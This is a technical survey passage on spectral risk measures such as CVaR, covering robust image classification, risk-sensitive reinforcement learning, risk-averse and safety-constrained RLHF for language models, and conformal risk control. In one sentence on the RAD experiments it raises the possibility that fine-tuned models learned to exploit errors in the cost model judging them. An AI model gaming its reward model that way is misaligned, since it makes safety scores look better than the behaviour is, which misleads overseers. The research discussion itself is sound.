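Spectral weights can lose their influence when a network fits a fixed training set exactly, because every loss is then zero. Researchers have also applied them to quantities generated anew during training: the losses on random changes to an input, an agent's total reward on each attempt at a task, and the scores of a language model's responses. These quantities are random, so a model usually cannot remove the bad outcomes by memorising them.

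### Random changes to an input

A classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too little for a person to notice. Data augmentation trains on randomly changed copies of each image and minimises their average loss. Adversarial training searches for the allowed change with the largest loss and trains on it. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method between the two that minimises the CVaR of the losses on random changes to each image.

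Suppose the five losses of model A (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.5) came from five random copies of one photograph. With data augmentation, the photograph's loss would be their average, 0.8. With adversarial training, it would be at least 2.5, because a deliberate search may find a worse change than any of the five. CVaR at α = 0.4 gives 1.65. The CVaR method then takes the plain average over all photographs, so a mislabelled photograph gets no more weight than any other, unlike in CVaR training over the whole data set.

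The designer chooses α, the share of changes on which the classifier may fail. Robey and colleagues initially wanted to minimise the value at risk for each image, i.e. the loss at the edge of the tail. This is hard to optimise, so they replaced it with CVaR, its tightest convex upper bound. For each batch, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw random changes for each image and compute the losses.
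2. Adjust a separate threshold for each image with a few gradient steps on the CVaR formula, drawing new changes each time.
3. Take a gradient step on the network's parameters, using only the losses above the thresholds.

Finding the threshold is a convex problem for any network, unlike finding the worst change. But with α = 0.01 and 20 copies per image, about four images in five have no copy above the threshold and contribute nothing to the gradient step. Curi and colleagues described the same weakness for small batches.

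Robey and colleagues also studied why robustness to most changes may reduce accuracy so little. They considered two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, with changes drawn from a ball of radius ε. For any fixed positive α up to one half, the best linear classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest ordinary error by an amount of order 1/√d. For adversarial robustness, the gap does not shrink as d grows.

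This is because only movement towards the other class matters, and a random change produces little of it. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. In a ball with that many dimensions, 99 per cent of random changes move a point less than about 4 per cent of ε towards the other class, while an attacker can move it the full ε.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and each could change by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In the fifth column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier is right on at least 99 per cent of the random changes.

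| Data set | Training | Unchanged images | Random changes, average | Right on 99% of changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 94.21 | 91.15 | 79.19 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | CVaR | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | Augmentation | 94.69 | 94.43 | 89.92 | 2.08 |
| SVHN | Adversarial (PGD) | 91.19 | 91.29 | 83.82 | 44.89 |
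| SVHN | CVaR | 95.00 | 94.81 | 91.74 | 3.11 |
| MNIST | Augmentation | 99.42 | 99.13 | 97.30 | 5.23 |
| MNIST | Adversarial (PGD) | 99.16 | 99.10 | 98.34 | 94.45 |
| MNIST | CVaR | 99.32 | 99.25 | 98.54 | 26.03 |

On CIFAR-10, CVaR training scored 9.4 points higher than augmentation on the 99 per cent criterion and 0.4 points lower on unchanged images. Robey and colleagues report that it beat every other method by more than six points, but their table shows 82.90 per cent for DALE, the best adversarial method, so the lead is 5.7 points. On MNIST, the gain over PGD is only 0.2 points.

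The CVaR-trained classifier has an accuracy of only 0.71 per cent on CIFAR-10 under a deliberate attack. It suits settings where changes to the images arise by chance, such as sensor noise, but cannot replace adversarial training where an attacker may choose them. Smaller values of α made the classifiers more accurate under attack and less accurate on unchanged images. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), restates the method and its results, and another chapter presents a method that minimises a quantile of the risk across data sources.

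### The return of a whole episode

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards. The return of an episode (one complete attempt) is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. Standard methods maximise the average return, while a spectral objective weights the possible returns by rank.

Higher returns are better, so the weights decrease from the lowest return to the highest, as they do when Acerbi weights profits. The agent maximises the weighted sum.

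The expected return of an episode is the average, over the possible first steps, of the expected return given each step. The agent can therefore choose its later actions without knowing what it has already earned. A spectral risk does not break down into steps in this way.

For example, suppose the first step of an episode pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses whether to accept a gamble that pays −2 or 4, also with equal probability. The table shows each possible policy's CVaR at α = 0.5, which is the average of the worse half of its returns.

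| When the agent gambles | Four equally likely returns | CVaR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Always | −2, 4, 1, 7 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Only after a first reward of 3 | 0, 0, 1, 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Only after a first reward of 0 | −2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.5 | 2 |

The best policy is to gamble after a bad start and play safe after a good one. An agent that calculates CVaR from scratch at the second step never gambles, because the worse half of the gamble's outcomes is −2 whatever happened before. Its CVaR over the whole episode and its average are both lower than the best policy's. Economists and control theorists call this conflict time inconsistency.

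*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* avoids the conflict by fixing a threshold for the whole episode, so that the agent only has to maximise an average. In the example, the right threshold is 3, and any return above 3 counts as 3. After a first reward of 0, the gamble counts as −2 or 3, and the average of 0.5 is better than the safe return of 0. After a first reward of 3, the gamble gives a total of 1 or 7, which counts as 1 or 3, and the average of 2 is worse than the safe return of 3.

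Other spectra are mixtures of CVaRs, so they need several thresholds. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of returns from the start of the episode, and compute the thresholds from its quantiles with an explicit formula.
2. Keep the thresholds fixed and improve the policy.

The second step uses an actor-critic method, in which one network (the critic) predicts the distribution of future returns and another (the actor) chooses the actions. Both receive the reward collected so far and the current discount factor, because the right action depends on how close the agent is to the thresholds. With a deterministic actor, the gradient multiplies the effect of a change in the action on each predicted return by the spectrum's value at the rank of the total return among all episodes. The designer chooses the spectrum, as in supervised training.

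The paper proves that no round of the exact method worsens the spectral risk, but the method can still miss the best policy. In the example, an agent that starts by never gambling has 0 as one of its best thresholds. With that threshold, the gamble after a bad start counts as −2 or 0, which is worse than playing safe, so the alternation can stay at a CVaR of 0 and never reach 0.5.

Most of the experiments maximised a mixture of the mean and CVaR, because CVaR alone ignores differences between good outcomes. The table compares this objective with standard training on the mean, using the algorithm TD3 when the agent could interact with the simulator and TD3BC when it could learn only from recorded data. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy. The tail score covers the worst 20 per cent of episodes, or the worst 10 per cent for the HIV task.

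| Task | Mean training: average | Mean training: tail | Mean-CVaR training: average | Mean-CVaR training: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, recorded data | 100.0 | 0.8 | 84.5 | 30.7 |
| HIV treatment, recorded data | 71.8 | 37.3 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| HalfCheetah robot, simulator | 82.2 | 76.4 | 97.7 | 93.3 |
| Walker2D robot, simulator | 82.3 | 67.0 | 97.2 | 93.6 |
| Hopper robot, simulator | 100.1 | 95.3 | 101.2 | 99.1 |
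| HalfCheetah, recorded data | 52.8 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 38.6 |
| Walker2D, recorded data | 86.3 | 69.8 | 88.7 | 81.9 |
| Hopper, recorded data | 68.3 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 43.4 |

In the portfolio task, the agent divided its money between US shares, gold and cash. It trained on the first 80 per cent of daily prices from 2005 to 2024 and was tested on the rest. Its tail score rose by 30 points while its average fell by 15, which is the expected trade-off. With CVaR alone, the tail score was 33.2, but its standard deviation across training runs was 40.6, so the result depended heavily on the random seed.

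The average return also rose on several other tasks, so the agents trained to maximise it cannot have reached its maximum. The robot tasks include random penalties, e.g. a 10 per cent chance at each step of losing 70 points when HalfCheetah runs too fast, and caution can help an agent avoid behaviour that is also bad on average. Part of the gain may come from the critic, which predicts a whole distribution in the new method but only an average in standard TD3.

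The clearest failure is on Hopper with recorded data, where performance falls by about 13 points in the tail and 14 on average. According to the paper, this happens because few recorded outcomes determine the lowest quantiles, so the critic estimates them poorly.

A trading simulation compared two agents that used the same algorithm and an exponential spectrum. They differed only in whether they applied the spectrum once to the whole episode's return or again at every step. The agent that applied it at every step was more conservative and earned less outside the tail.

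### Fine-tuning on the worst responses

The earlier language-model examples weighted fixed training texts by their loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains on responses that the language model generates. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high average reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. Because the objective averages rewards, many pleasant responses can outweigh one toxic response.

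The algorithm in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) generates one response to each prompt in a batch, scores the responses, keeps the lowest-scoring share and uses it to update the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. This resembles Ordered SGD, except that it selects generated responses instead of training examples.

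A batch of failures contains little that the model can learn to imitate, so Chaudhary and colleagues start with a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text. They use the full batch at first, then reduce the number of responses at a constant rate until a share α remains. The designer sets α and the schedule.

The algorithm ranks responses to different prompts together. If a prompt opens with an insult, most continuations score badly, so hostile prompts get more weight. The tail scores in the experiments likewise average over the most negative or toxic prompts rather than the worst responses to each prompt. The table gives these scores for GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Higher scores mean more positive or less toxic text.

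| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing film reviews (IMDB) | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Completing online comments (Jigsaw) | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Completing RealToxicityPrompts texts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film-review scores varied considerably across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version. The gains on the toxicity tasks were smaller but more consistent. In a single run with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the tail score for film reviews rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

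The average return in the training batches fell relative to RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to each batch having fewer high-return responses. On test prompts, they found that the risk-averse models did better both overall and in the tail, but were less fluent. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a given text, rose from 44.3 with RLHF to 47.4 on a fixed set of positive reviews.

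Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The selection may push the model harder towards positive text in general, since the average would probably have fallen if the method only moved effort from easy prompts to hard ones. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker penalty might achieve part of the same gain.

### Lower safety costs at every rank

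Safe RLHF trains separate models for helpfulness and safety instead of combining both in a single reward. One model scores helpfulness, and the other assigns a safety cost, which is high for harmful responses. The method then maximises average helpfulness subject to a limit on the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, published in March 2026, introduces a method called RAD, which replaces this limit with a comparison of sorted costs.

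RAD is based on first-order stochastic dominance. For two sorted lists of equal length, this means that each cost in one list is no higher than the cost at the same rank in the other. If the new model's costs meet this condition relative to the reference model's, every spectral risk is also no higher, because the weights are non-negative. Training for this condition can therefore control all spectral risks together.

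Full dominance is hard to enforce during training, so RAD requires a minimum amount of improvement:

Σ wᵢ(bᵢ − cᵢ)₊ ≥ κ,

where cᵢ is the new model's cost at rank i and bᵢ is the reference model's. The designer chooses the weights wᵢ and the minimum κ. CVaR weights, for example, count only improvements among the highest costs.

This condition is weaker than dominance because it ignores ranks at which the new model is worse. Suppose the reference costs are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the new costs are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 13. With CVaR weights at α = 0.4, the fourth rank contributes 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the fifth contributes nothing. The condition therefore holds for κ = 2, although CVaR is 7 for both models. According to the paper, spectral risk falls by at least κ only if the new model is also no worse at any rank with positive weight, and cost increases at those ranks typically approach zero as training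 converges.

To estimate the gradient, RAD treats the comparison as an optimal-transport problem, in which one set of costs is moved onto another with the smallest total penalty. An entropy term makes the solution smooth, so its derivative measures how much reducing each quantile would help. RAD then gives each response its helpfulness score plus a bonus for every quantile at or above the response's own cost. The training step makes responses with high totals more likely.

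The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The table compares four choices of weights with Safe RLHF, using averages over three runs. A positive reduction means a lower cost than under Safe RLHF.

| Weights in RAD | Safe responses | Reduction in the weighted cost | Reduction in the average cost |
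|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Extremile, r = 2 | 94% | −0.5 | −7.3 |
| Exponential | 96% | 22.2 | 8.2 |
| CVaR | 97% | 56.6 | −12.5 |

Safe RLHF gave safe responses to 93 per cent of the prompts, compared with 55 per cent for the model before reinforcement learning. The paper does not normalise the weights, so values in the third column can be compared between rows only by sign. As expected, CVaR lowered the tail cost and raised the average cost. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF. The exponential weights reduced the tail cost with about the same helpfulness, while the extremile brought no clear benefit. The changes in average cost for the equal and exponential weights are smaller than their standard deviations of about 11.

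The cost model that judged these responses had also guided the training, so the models may have learned to exploit its mistakes. Another test used GPT-4o-mini to judge responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the exponentially weighted model's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.0 per cent of cases and more harmful in 19.9 per cent. For the CVaR model, the figures were 28.6 and 24.9 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

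### Choosing the risk level after training

A medical service may need a more cautious model than a creative-writing tool. The methods above require a separate training run for each level of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes α as an input, so the user can choose α for each request.

During training, the algorithm draws prompts and values of α and generates several responses for each pair. It applies the CVaR threshold formula to the responses to a single prompt, so it does not confuse a hard prompt with a bad response. A small network predicts the threshold λ from the prompt and α. A response with return G, which is its reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference model, gets the score

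λ − (λ − G)₊/α.

With λ = 2 and α = 0.2, returns of 5, 3 and 1 get scores of 2, 2 and −3. Both good responses stay in the update to contrast with the bad one, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues' selection method would discard them if they ranked above its cut-off. The full gradient also includes a term for the penalty.

The value of α controls how the model mixes five sets of additional parameters in its attention layers. These sets add about 1 per cent to the number of parameters and 8 per cent to the training time. Writing α into the prompt instead gave less reliable control.

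In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. The table shows the results on a safety task, where the score is the negative harmfulness cost, averaged over the worst share of responses.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
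| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate risk-averse model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single conditioned model almost matches the four separate ones, but so does the model with α fixed at 0.1, and the differences are smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.2. On this task, a developer could use the most cautious model (α = 0.1) for everyone and lose almost nothing, even on the worst 80 per cent, the measure closest to an average. The model trained at α = 0.9 should have done well on that measure but scored lowest of the fine-tuned models, so some of the differences may come from how well training worked rather than from a trade-off between goals.

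The results for completing film reviews better support an adjustable level. On the worst 80 per cent, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model fixed at α = 0.1 scored 0.79, though both scores varied by at least 0.2 between runs. On the worst 20 per cent, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.67 and 0.66.

Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to judge safety. It rated the separately trained models safer in 52.5 to 56.4 per cent of comparisons, which suggests that a single model, though more convenient, is slightly less safe. They offer no rule for choosing α and warn that a user could raise it to make a model less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend limiting users to a tested range of values.

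### Bounding the risk after training

*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* adjusts a safety margin without changing the predictor. In its simulations, a vehicle predicts an obstacle's position and keeps a margin around it. The loss is the prediction error minus the margin. The method weights the loss in each of 1,000 calibration cases by the spectrum's value at that loss's estimated rank. It then chooses the smallest margin that keeps the weighted average below a limit, after allowing for one new case with the largest possible loss. With CVaR over the worst 10 per cent and predictions deliberately shifted by half a metre in each direction, the vehicle avoided the obstacle in all 1,000 runs, compared with 67.5 per cent for a planner that sampled from the faulty predictions. The method broke the risk limit in 6.0 per cent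 of runs and took an average of 49.9 milliseconds to plan, compared with 52.9 per cent and 104.9 milliseconds for the other planner. The other planner had no calibration data, so the comparison shows the value of calibration more than that of any particular spectrum. Some violations remained because the guarantee covers the average over all obstacle paths, not each path separately. The guarantee also assumes that the true distribution of losses is known, but the method has to estimate it from a further 100 cases.
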